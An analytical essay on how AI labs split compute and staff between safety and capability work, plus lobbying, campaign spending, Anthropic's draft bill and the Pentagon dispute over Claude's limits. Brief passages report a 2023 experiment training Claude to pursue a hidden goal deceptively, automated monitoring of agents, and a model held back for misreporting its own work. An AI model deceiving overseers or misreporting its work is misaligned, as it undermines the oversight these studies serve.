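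Suppose a lab has 10 safety researchers and 90 capability researchers, who each do one unit of research. If AI agents do another 900 units, and 6 per cent of their computing power goes to safety, safety's share of all research falls from 10 per cent to 6.4 per cent.

If 10 people move from capability to safety but the lab divides the agents' computing power as before, safety's share rises only to 7.4 per cent. If nobody moves but the lab gives safety 12 per cent of that computing power, the share rises to 11.8 per cent.

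This assumes that 10 safety researchers can direct as many agents as the lab gives them. Anthropic's engineers now spend more of their time directing AI and reviewing its work, and there is a limit to how much one person can review. If each safety researcher in the example could keep up with at most six units of agents' work, the ten could use only 60 units, and most of the extra computing power would go unused. The lab would then need more people, especially people who can tell a good safety experiment from a bad one.

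Anthropic already uses AI for much of the checking too. According to Mint, a monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agents' activity each week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious reach a human. The number of people who review those 50 cases would be a poor measure of how closely Anthropic watches its agents.

### Headcount, papers and other measures

Researchers have also counted publications. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that safety made up about 2 per cent of AI research worldwide, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. Of some 170,000 AI papers American authors published between 2017 and 2021, 5 per cent concerned safety. The researchers used a broad definition of safety that went beyond catastrophic risks, so a narrower one would have given lower figures.

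Paper counts are a better measure of research at universities than at labs. OpenAI did not appear as a major contributor to AI research in the Georgetown study, though it was already a leading developer. A lab can also raise the safety share of its publications by keeping its capability research secret, which commercial pressure already encourages.

Headcount includes people whose work is unpublished, but it doesn't measure the resources they have. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 members when it closed, and its main complaint was a lack of chips. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, but many do no research, and an engineer who improves a training stage that makes models both more capable and more honest can't be counted as only safety or only capability staff.

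| Measure | How it could rise without more safety research | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research compute | A large training run ends | Research that needs expertise more than chips |
| Share of published papers | The lab stops publishing capability research | Unpublished work |
| Share of staff | Managers change job titles | The chips and AI agents each person can use |
| Share of spending | Safety researchers get a pay rise | What the money achieves |

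Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's own version of the first problem, which is that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. A lab could partly fix this by publishing its compute and headcount figures together. Many safety staff with few chips would suggest a team short of computing power, as Superalignment was. If the lab instead had hardly any safety staff but used many chips for safety, that would suggest it was mostly running automated tests.

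### Choosing among safety projects

Even a perfect measure of safety's share of resources would not show which safety research a lab had chosen to do. Anthropic says the mission of its interpretability team is to understand how large language models work internally, as a foundation for safety.

The company's Frontier Red Team instead analyses what frontier models mean for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. Both kinds of work would normally count as safety, so the 6 per cent figure would not change if Anthropic moved chips from one team to the other.

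Commercial pressure probably favours safety work with immediate uses over longer-term research. Colleagues need the results of pre-release model testing within weeks, whereas a team trying to explain a whole network may have no results for them to use for years. Similar pressure at OpenAI favoured people who could help restart training over those studying how to control much smarter systems.

A lab may still be right to favour quick results. If AI agents will soon do most of the research, an explanation that takes five years to produce could come too late to influence the systems that matter. But a lab that favoured quick results would do less research on how models work internally. Universities could do some of that research, but they have fewer chips and less access to the strongest models.

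### Who should give up the computing power

A lab that wants to do more safety research must take chips from something else. Gan (November 2026) models a single lab to work out whether they should come from customers or capability researchers. The lab starts with 50 per cent of its chips going to capability research, 5 per cent to safety and 45 per cent to customers. A regulator then tries to make a catastrophic loss of control over AI as unlikely as possible, while limiting how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities are delayed.

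Taking the chips from customers reduces their service now but doesn't delay new models, whereas taking them from capability research slows progress. The speed of research is proportional to the square root of the compute it uses, so halving its share of compute cuts its speed to about 71 per cent of what it was. The lab keeps buying chips in the meantime, which shortens the delay, so research that would have taken 18 months takes about 22.

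The risk in any month is

risk = (h + k × v) / e^S,

where h is the danger of having models as capable as the current ones, k is the danger in each step up in capability, v is the speed of progress and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower progress gives S more time to grow before each new model arrives. It also leaves the lab exposed to h for more months. Adding 0.69 to S halves every later risk, which is why Gan's lab does much of its safety work early.

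Extra chips help safety research, but with diminishing returns. Gan assumes that half of the lab's safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because people learn from studying models already in use. Doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 per cent therefore speeds up that learning by only about a fifth.

Whether chips for safety work should come from customers or from capability research depends mainly on whether customers can use the research chips freed when the dangerous period ends. If customers can use all of them at once, finishing late harms customers a great deal. Taking chips from customers is then the better choice, because it removes 0.084 of the total hazard for each unit of service customers lose, compared with 0.062 for taking chips from research. If customers can't use any of the freed chips, delay harms them much less. Taking chips from research then removes 0.111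 per unit of lost service and becomes the better choice.

Once capability research has more than 64 per cent of the lab's compute, it should give up the chips even if customers could use every chip freed, because cutting a very large research budget causes relatively little delay.

Gan places Anthropic beyond that point because at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. But that share includes free access to Claude, safety research and other departments' use of Claude. Subtracting the highest estimate for free access leaves 66 per cent, and taking 6 per cent of that remainder off for safety research leaves 62. If nothing is subtracted for free access, taking 6 per cent off the original 73 leaves 69. Anthropic could therefore be on either side of that point, and the published accounts are not detailed enough to determine which.

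In the main result, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, assuming customers give up services worth 11.5 per cent of what they would have received during the dangerous period. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. Cutting capability research as well improves the main result by less than one percentage point, though it helps more when customers have already given up a lot.

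These percentages are scenario inputs and the results calculated from them, and Gan says they are not estimates. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan used another judgement from that example to set how productive safety research is in the model, so that a year's pause at the start would lower the risk to 40 per cent. If safety research achieves less than this, the fall would be smaller than 24 points. The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the top human experts, which many safety researchers would dispute.

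### Whether joining a lab's safety team helps

Gan treats safety and capability as separate kinds of work in the main results. A researcher deciding whether to join a lab can't assume they are separate, because the same discovery may make models both safer and more profitable.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that would put safety first. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes their view that leading on safety requires building advanced models. It also describes a 2023 experiment that shows why someone might agree. Evan Hubinger's team wanted to train a version of Claude that seemed to follow an ordinary public goal while secretly trying to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and then see whether standard training removed the deception. This required a model that could deceive people, and the results would be of little use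 in selling a better chatbot.

Critics object to the company more than to experiments like this. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes the commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are sincere but accuses the company of "tractability washing". He argues that Anthropic, by building AI, makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build it. Rob Miles, who makes AI safety videos, debated Shapira and thought Anthropic was well positioned to handle the safety problem, but he too said it would be better if nobody were progressing towards superintelligence.

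A safety researcher could contribute to the harm Shapira describes by making the company look more responsible, even if their work has no technical spillover. This effect is hard to measure. Anthropic has other ways to appear responsible, and one more recruit probably adds very little to its reputation, though a famous one might add more.

The amended prospectus gives better evidence of spillover. Anthropic says it expects its safety investments to let it "responsibly realise substantially more leverage from Claude" when developing new models, so it expects safety research to let it automate more of its capability research. An investor would regard that as a benefit, but a researcher who joined to slow AI development might see it as a reason to leave.

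The effect of safety research depends largely on what the lab would do without it. If the lab would automate its work anyway, better safety methods make that less dangerous. If it would wait for such methods, inventing them also allows the automation to begin. Anthropic has said that it won't slow the frontier on its own, according to thezvi, which suggests that its work would continue either way. OpenAI, however, held back GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on alignment tests. Fixing that model's tendency to misreport its own work would have made it safer and also led to its release.

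People often add that someone else would take the job. If the next candidate is 80 per cent as good, the person who joins adds only a fifth of the safety research they do, and only a fifth of the spillover. Replacement therefore makes the decision matter less, but it doesn't change whether the work does more good than harm. It also makes the alternative more important, because an able researcher might be much harder to replace at a government institute that pays a third as much.

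The case for joining seems strongest when the lab can't fill the post and the research would have little commercial use. Hubinger's experiment probably had little commercial use in 2023. That is less likely to be true of work on making models follow instructions more reliably, because every lab already has a strong reason to pay for it.

### Setting a minimum share

Some researchers don't want to leave the split to the labs. Gan recounts that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A third of Anthropic's research compute would be more than five times safety's share in the July sample. The AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of compute for serving customers and for safety research that labs conduct openly.

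A minimum share for safety gives labs a reason to relabel other work as safety work. Suppose 66 of a lab's 100 units of compute go to research, and 4 of those 66 go to safety. If a rule required a third of research compute to go to safety, the lab would need another 18 units. It could move them from capability research, or it could argue that 18 units of its existing training count as safety because they make models more honest. Relabeling is hard to prevent because the lab might be right.

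Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, instead propose capping capability research at 15 per cent of compute. In an example with a slightly looser limit, capability research's share falls from 66 to 20 per cent, the share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent, and the share for research that doesn't add to capability rises from 4 to 11 per cent. A cap therefore frees a lot of compute without ensuring that safety researchers get most of it. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year. They think this delay most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

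Either rule would need reliable accounts. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any plan to slow AI down would need auditors to check how labs use their chips, because a lab could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. In a longer version of the cap proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that labs record the chips, user, model and data behind each computing job. They accept that a lab under pressure could cheat a basic version of this system, but think that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

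If the error is 6 per cent of a lab's compute, it would be larger than the whole share Anthropic seems to have used for safety. An auditor could tell whether capability research had fallen from 66 to 20 per cent, but might miss a doubling of safety research from 4 to 8 per cent. This is a good reason to start with a cap on capability research, even if the real aim is more safety research.

Westover and Sheffield would simplify the accounts further by ignoring activities that use little compute. That makes sense for a rule meant to slow capability research. But it wouldn't protect safety researchers whose work is mostly careful thought, because a lab could cut their posts without breaking the rule.

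A proposal from the think tank IFP would have governments reward companies for shifting compute and talent to making automated AI research safer or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. The rewards would begin only after automated AI research passed thresholds for severe risk. Because a company could collect them by building new applications, the proposal might move many people out of capability research but few of them into safety.

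A minimum share of compute would affect people less directly. A lab that had to devote five times as many chips to safety would want more researchers who could use them well, and would probably have to pay more to get them. But it could also satisfy the auditor by running its existing safety tests on five times as many chips, which would teach researchers little.

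## Company money and staff spent on shaping AI rules

A new law can be expensive for a lab. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) notes that federal requirements could cut profits by slowing model releases or forcing companies to change how their products perform. Suppose a law would cost a lab $200 million a year, and $10 million of lobbying would lower its chance of passing by 10 percentage points. The lobbying would save the lab an expected $20 million for each year the law would have lasted. Safety staff might find cheaper ways to comply, but the lab would still have to pay them and do the compliance work every year.

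The saving also goes to labs that paid nothing for the lobbying, so each has some reason to leave it to the others.

### A contest that uses up half the prize

The economist Gordon Tullock gave the standard model of this kind of spending. Two sides compete for a prize worth V. If one spends x and the other spends y, the first wins with probability x / (x + y), so its expected gain is

V × x / (x + y) − x.

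An extra dollar raises the first side's chance of winning by y / (x + y)². It keeps spending until that dollar brings in exactly one dollar:

V × y / (x + y)² = 1.

Both sides face the same problem, so they spend the same amount. Putting y = x into the equation gives x = V/4. For a prize of $200 million, each side spends $50 million, and together they spend half the value of the prize. Each has an even chance of winning, the same as if both had spent one dollar. But if only one side stops spending, it is certain to lose.

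Supporters and opponents of a safety rule often don't care about it equally. The rule may help millions of people a little, few of whom will pay to campaign for it, while its costs fall on a handful of companies. If the labs would pay up to 100 to avoid the rule, and its supporters can raise money only as if it were worth 25 to them, the labs spend 16, the supporters spend 4, and the labs win four times in five.

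Blocking a law is also easier than passing one. A federal bill has to get through both chambers of Congress and avoid a presidential veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Suppose each dollar spent on blocking counts for three spent on passing, and both sides value winning at 100. They still spend the same amount, 18.75 each, but the blocking side wins three times out of four.

### What the labs spend in Washington

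American companies report their federal lobbying every quarter. In its filing for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported spending $1.56 million, more than four times the figure a year earlier. The table, in millions of dollars, combines this figure with others from *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026), Quartz (2026) and, for the third quarter, Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

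| Company | Jan–Mar 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.36 | 1.56 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| OpenAI | 0.56 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 1.53 |

Anthropic spent $5.64 million on lobbying in nine months, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. The older technology companies spend more. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 and Alphabet spent $4.13 million, though both also lobby on issues that have little to do with frontier models.

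These are small sums for a frontier lab. Anthropic's lobbying in the first half of 2026 cost about 1% of the roughly $360 million estimated earlier for its safety computing. Much of the lobbying doesn't concern catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists export controls, children's safety online, energy for data centres, health care, defence purchasing and the effect of AI on jobs. However, the federal filings leave out state lobbying, campaign money and gifts to advocacy groups.

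Anthropic's two filings list the same seven in-house lobbyists. Munis reports that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, 174 of them at Alphabet and Meta.

*Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI in 2025. They made up 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists, up from 11 per cent in 2022. Corporate clients accounted for 82 per cent of the hiring. The count includes anyone who mentioned AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles in a filing even once, and many of these lobbyists work for hospitals, banks or shops. The count is good evidence that companies of all kinds now care about AI rules, but it shows little about how many skilled people the labs themselves have assigned to influencing those rules.

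### Campaign money on both sides

A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The largest one in AI, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and opposes rules that it thinks would unduly delay AI development. It and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of that year, according to NOTUS (2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and its two founders together gave $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million.

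Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded the nonprofit Public First Action to oppose it. The group campaigns for AI safeguards and has several super PACs tied to it. Anthropic gave the group $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July, on condition that the money not be used to influence any candidate's election (Anthropic, 2026).

The condition on Anthropic's money probably matters less than it appears to, because if the money pays for public education that the group would have funded anyway, it frees other donors' money for elections. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, so at least $60 million had come from other donors. The nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to one of its super PACs in the second quarter, according to Axios'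 *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Anthropic and its staff have also funded politics more directly. Chief executive Dario Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC tied to Public First Action, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million. Days before the November election, the company gave $900,000 to Democratic Party committees and voter-turnout efforts in California, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026).

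The two networks clashed most directly over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on frontier AI safety and ran for Congress in Manhattan. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Leading the Future's spending against him at $8 million and Public First's spending for him at $15 million. In Tullock's model, Public First's share of the $23 million total would give Bores a 65 per cent chance of winning. He lost the Democratic primary in June, which could easily happen by chance at those odds.

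Winning may have hurt Leading the Future more than it helped. Public First Action said on 30 June that it had raised $20 million in ten days, and its organisers credited a backlash against industry spending. Leading the Future then grew cautious. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

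In the end Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Voters elected 10 of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed and at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48. Leading the Future had the higher win rate partly because it backed many candidates in safe seats, who would have won without its money.

Campaign figures show money on both sides of AI regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told reporters that all of it was on the side of no regulation. The industry may still have spent more overall. Meta put $65 million into its own political effort and then withdrew $25 million, and counting the remaining $40 million would put the industry side ahead.

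This spending is surprisingly small compared with what is at stake. If the two networks had each spent a quarter of the prize, as in Tullock's model, the prize would have been worth about $234 million. OpenAI and Anthropic are seeking valuations of up to $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, according to Infobae. A rule that changed those valuations by 1 per cent would be worth $29 billion to the two companies, and in the same model a side competing for that amount would spend more than $7 billion.

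Economists call this gap between stakes and spending the Tullock paradox. One likely reason is that money is a very unreliable way to win politicians' support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later favoured state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Voters can also punish a candidate for taking the money. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

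Some of the spending makes more sense as a way to gain access to politicians than to change who wins. Public First Action announced support for a slate of Republicans that included Max Miller, a congressman from Ohio, while an affiliated super PAC spent more than $512,000 on primary advertising for Brian Poindexter, his Democratic opponent. The New Republic's *What All the AI Spending in This Ohio District Race Is Really* (2026) criticised this as an attempt to shape the race itself. Backing both men could at least give the group an ally in office whichever one won.

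### OpenAI's president drops a donation

The Brockmans had promised Leading the Future another $25 million. Greg Brockman argued that a few politicians were risking their popularity by supporting AI and deserved help, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. OpenAI said the couple's gifts were personal.

Many OpenAI employees wanted the company to distance itself further from the political group Leading the Future. At a tense meeting in May 2026, they pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to explain the company's links to the group. On 1 June, OpenAI published a statement that no outside political group spoke for it. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* then reported that the director of a nonprofit affiliated with the group had named OpenAI as one of his four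 funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future denied that the company had paid for any of this. OpenAI confirmed that the group's organisers had consulted Lehane when they set it up, but said he was no longer involved.

The objections grew after Leading the Future helped defeat Bores. In September, The New York Times reported that the Brockmans had cancelled the second donation. Brockman said the group had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026). He did not say he had changed his mind about AI policy, so the most likely reason is that he wanted to end a dispute with employees who are hard to replace.

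Other donors were also pulling back, and OpenAI's researchers had no leverage over them. Meta withdrew its $25 million that autumn, and the venture capitalist Ron Conway said in October that he would not give to Leading the Future again. Brockman might therefore have pulled out even if his staff had said nothing, though perhaps later.

The cancelled gift would have added about four fifths to the $31.5 million that Leading the Future held mid-year. But the group spent modestly on the general election, so it doesn't seem to have been short of money. The researchers' victory therefore probably had little effect on who entered Congress.

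OpenAI's change of position may have mattered more. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California. Curi reports that, besides facing pressure from staff, companies had come to see regulation as inevitable and were trying to make it as favourable as possible. A lab that doesn't expect to block a rule can still gain a great deal by influencing what it contains.

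The researchers' influence also made OpenAI a less predictable negotiator. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that the researchers had "neutered" the company, although a White House official called OpenAI an incredible partner.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately showing lawmakers a draft federal law on AI safety. The draft would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, publish safety plans and submit to outside evaluators. In exchange, it would have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

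Under Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill, only one federal agency, the Commerce Department, could have moved to block a model, and it would have had to ask a federal judge. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives the threshold as a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

The safety advocate Nathan Calvin said the bill would leave people less protected against catastrophe than they are under existing law. He objected most to the combination of a provision that seemed to stop states from halting a dangerous model and another that made it very hard for the federal government to halt one. The draft would have required a judge to consider the harm to the developer, but not the harm from leaving the model running.

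Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was less critical. In comments collected in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, he called the bill fairly reasonable and said it was more than other frontier labs had offered, but he thought it weaker in key ways than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill already before the House. He did see a case for limiting the power to shut down models, because a president who disliked a particular lab could abuse that power.

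In June the government had used that power against Anthropic, forcing it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A company could have written the same clause to protect its revenue or because it sincerely feared political abuse, so it's impossible to tell from the wording which motive was stronger.

The override of state law is easier to judge because Anthropic had set its own standard. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company lobbied in 2025 against a federal bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic said Congress should override state law only with rules at least as strong as the strongest in the framework. Bores pointed out that the draft was weaker than the framework and, in places, than existing state laws.

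Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered on 18 October in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He promised to revise the language on state law and reconsider the thresholds. He also said that some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass any AI law that didn't limit regulation. If he is right, Congress may not pass a federal law unless it overrides some state rules. thezvi thought this was far too large a concession when support for regulation was growing, but he accepted that the provision letting a court halt a lab's internal use of a model was a big improvement.

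The draft also had critics on the other side. *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, thought it would cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups. Anthropic's June framework applied only to companies that developed very large models and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research, so it would have covered few start-ups.

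Calvin then published a longer list of complaints about Anthropic, and Amodei replied in public. In the reply, which thezvi reprinted, he listed things Anthropic had done for safety to its own disadvantage. He said it had kept its Mythos models from general release between February and June while it built stronger safeguards, and had filtered biology questions so strictly that competitors used this to win customers. It had also argued for a stronger version of SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, than the one that passed. Amodei accepted that Anthropic had made mistakes but defended its strategy of raising industry standards by being both responsible and at the frontier.

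The list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety. It doesn't answer the complaint about the draft, because a company can make real sacrifices and still ask for a weak law. SB 53 is also an awkward example for Amodei, because one critic calculated that the leaked bill would have replaced almost all of it.

### Whether lobbyists could have been safety researchers

Anthropic's lobbyists mostly come from politics. According to the company's first-quarter filing, Cimino worked for Congress's Financial Services Committee from 2007 to 2012. Benjamin Merkel spent about 12 years with Senator Murray and then handled relations with the Senate for President Biden. Justin Maturo was deputy chief of staff to a member of Congress until January 2026, and Anthropic listed him as a lobbyist that same quarter. Nothing in these careers suggests that the lobbyists would otherwise have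 done technical safety research, such as training models to reveal hidden goals.

The labs' policy teams compete more directly with government for staff. Anthropic hired Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the federal AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, another former Biden official. People like them know how agencies work and could have helped the government write or enforce rules. Albergotti reports that officials in Trump's White House complained about the hires.

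This most resembles the version of the 100-researcher example in which lobbyists and researchers are separate groups, so spending more on lobbying doesn't take people away from safety teams. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action would have paid 114 alignment researchers its advertised minimum salary for a year, but a lab that struggles to recruit such people can't easily get more research by spending more.

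Policy work and research overlap somewhat, mostly in how researchers spend their time. When OpenAI issued a statement distancing itself from Leading the Future, Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher at OpenAI, was pleased that employees could now show it to congressional staff. He evidently expected researchers to have such conversations. Time spent on them doesn't appear in any lobbying total, and he would still count as a researcher in any headcount.

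Researchers can also end up doing influence work without changing jobs. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in 2025 and suggested that the company was moving away from impartial research towards work that promoted it. Mark Chen's reply in The Irish Times defended the amount of long-term research OpenAI did. That doesn't settle whether the research was impartial, since a well-funded team could still feel pressure to publish only welcome findings.

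Cunningham's complaint is one person's view, and it concerns economists rather than safety researchers. But the same pressure could easily affect safety research, because a lab arguing for lenient rules would rather not publish evidence that its models are hard to control. Outsiders could look for this by comparing the list of studies a team started to the list it published, if the lab let them see both.

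### When advocacy does more than research

In Tullock's model, lobbying spending is pure waste because it only determines who gets the prize. Baumol's unproductive entrepreneurs similarly use their talent to capture wealth rather than create it. Spending to shape a safety rule is different if the rule prevents harm to people who take no part in the contest.

In the contest where labs spend 16 to defeat a rule and its supporters spend 4, the supporters win a fifth of the time. If the rule is worth 400 to the public, their campaign produces an expected benefit of 80. The two sides spend 20 between them, and the rule itself imposes an expected cost of another 20 on the labs, so the campaign is worthwhile. If the rule is worth only 50 to the public, the expected benefit is 10, well below the total cost of 40. The same lobbying can therefore be productive or wasteful, depending on how much the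 rule is worth to the public.

A company can also lobby for something that helps both itself and the public. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI lobbied for antitrust protection for competitors that share information. The protection could let labs warn one another about dangerous behaviour in their models. It could also help them coordinate against their customers, so the details of the exemption would be important.

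The example with 100 researchers allows a rough comparison between an advocate and a safety researcher. In that example, a rule that rewarded safety work raised the number of safety researchers from 10 to 30, a gain of 20. Someone who leaves safety research to campaign for the rule would therefore need to raise its chance of passing by 5 percentage points to add one researcher on average and make up for their own departure. Few people could do this for a federal law that thousands of lobbyists are already working on. It is more plausible for a state bill, where one expert who can explain how a safety test works may be the only one the legislators meet.

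Improving a rule that is going to pass anyway can be worth even more. The rule open to lobbying left no one in safety work and the well-designed one left 30 people, so an advocate who tries to turn the first into the second breaks even with just over a 3 per cent chance of success. Critics of Anthropic's draft bill did something like this in October. A few people read it over a weekend and published their objections, and the company promised changes two days after the leak. The value of their work depends on what the revised bill contains, and the company had not published it by early November.

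## Government purchasing and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can use procurement rules to influence labs without passing a law. It sets a condition, such as an independent test of every new model, and a lab that wants the sale pays people to meet it. Other customers may then set the same condition, because copying the government takes less work than writing their own or because they sell to the government themselves.

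A lab gains from meeting the condition if

m × (G + K) > c,

where G is its yearly sales to the government, K is its sales to other customers who insist on the same condition, m is the share of those sales it keeps after the cost of serving them, and c is the yearly cost of meeting the condition. Suppose a lab sells $300 million a year to the government and keeps half. It would spend up to $150 million on a condition that nobody else copies, enough for 150 posts at $1 million each. If the condition cost $200 million, the lab would give up the government's business unless customers worth another $100 million a year also insisted on it.

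A government's purchasing conditions can also work against safety. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted the company to remove safety limits, and by agreeing Anthropic would have lost whatever benefits those limits brought.

### The dispute over two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its usage policy eventually allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

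That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its own AI platform and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put a similar provision, allowing "any lawful use", into every contract through which the department buys AI.

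The Pentagon also worried about who would control an operation. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, said Anthropic had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. Then an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

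On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a security risk and essential to defence.

Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

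### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company went to two courts.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the code on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
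| Do Anthropic's limits count? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the appeals court looked at what a supplier does to a product, regardless of the supplier's motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which the majority considered manipulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought manipulation should cover only hostile or deceptive acts, because the word is listed alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously". She also thought the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

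The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted against Anthropic. If the appeals court is right, a lab can criticise the government freely but faces consequences for keeping its limits. If the California court is right, the government was responding to the criticism itself, which would also discourage researchers from speaking in public.

The appeals court relied on the order of events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the court's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon gave it more work. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. The Pentagon acted only after he refused the term.

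Judge Rita Lin, in California, relied more on what officials wrote. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and grown further when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The two limits had been in force while Anthropic passed 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret clearance, and nobody had called them a security risk.

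Each court explains part of what happened. The refusal is the most likely reason the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing even unrelated business with the company. That wider ban looks much more like punishment. Lin struck it down, but the appeals court's ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon.

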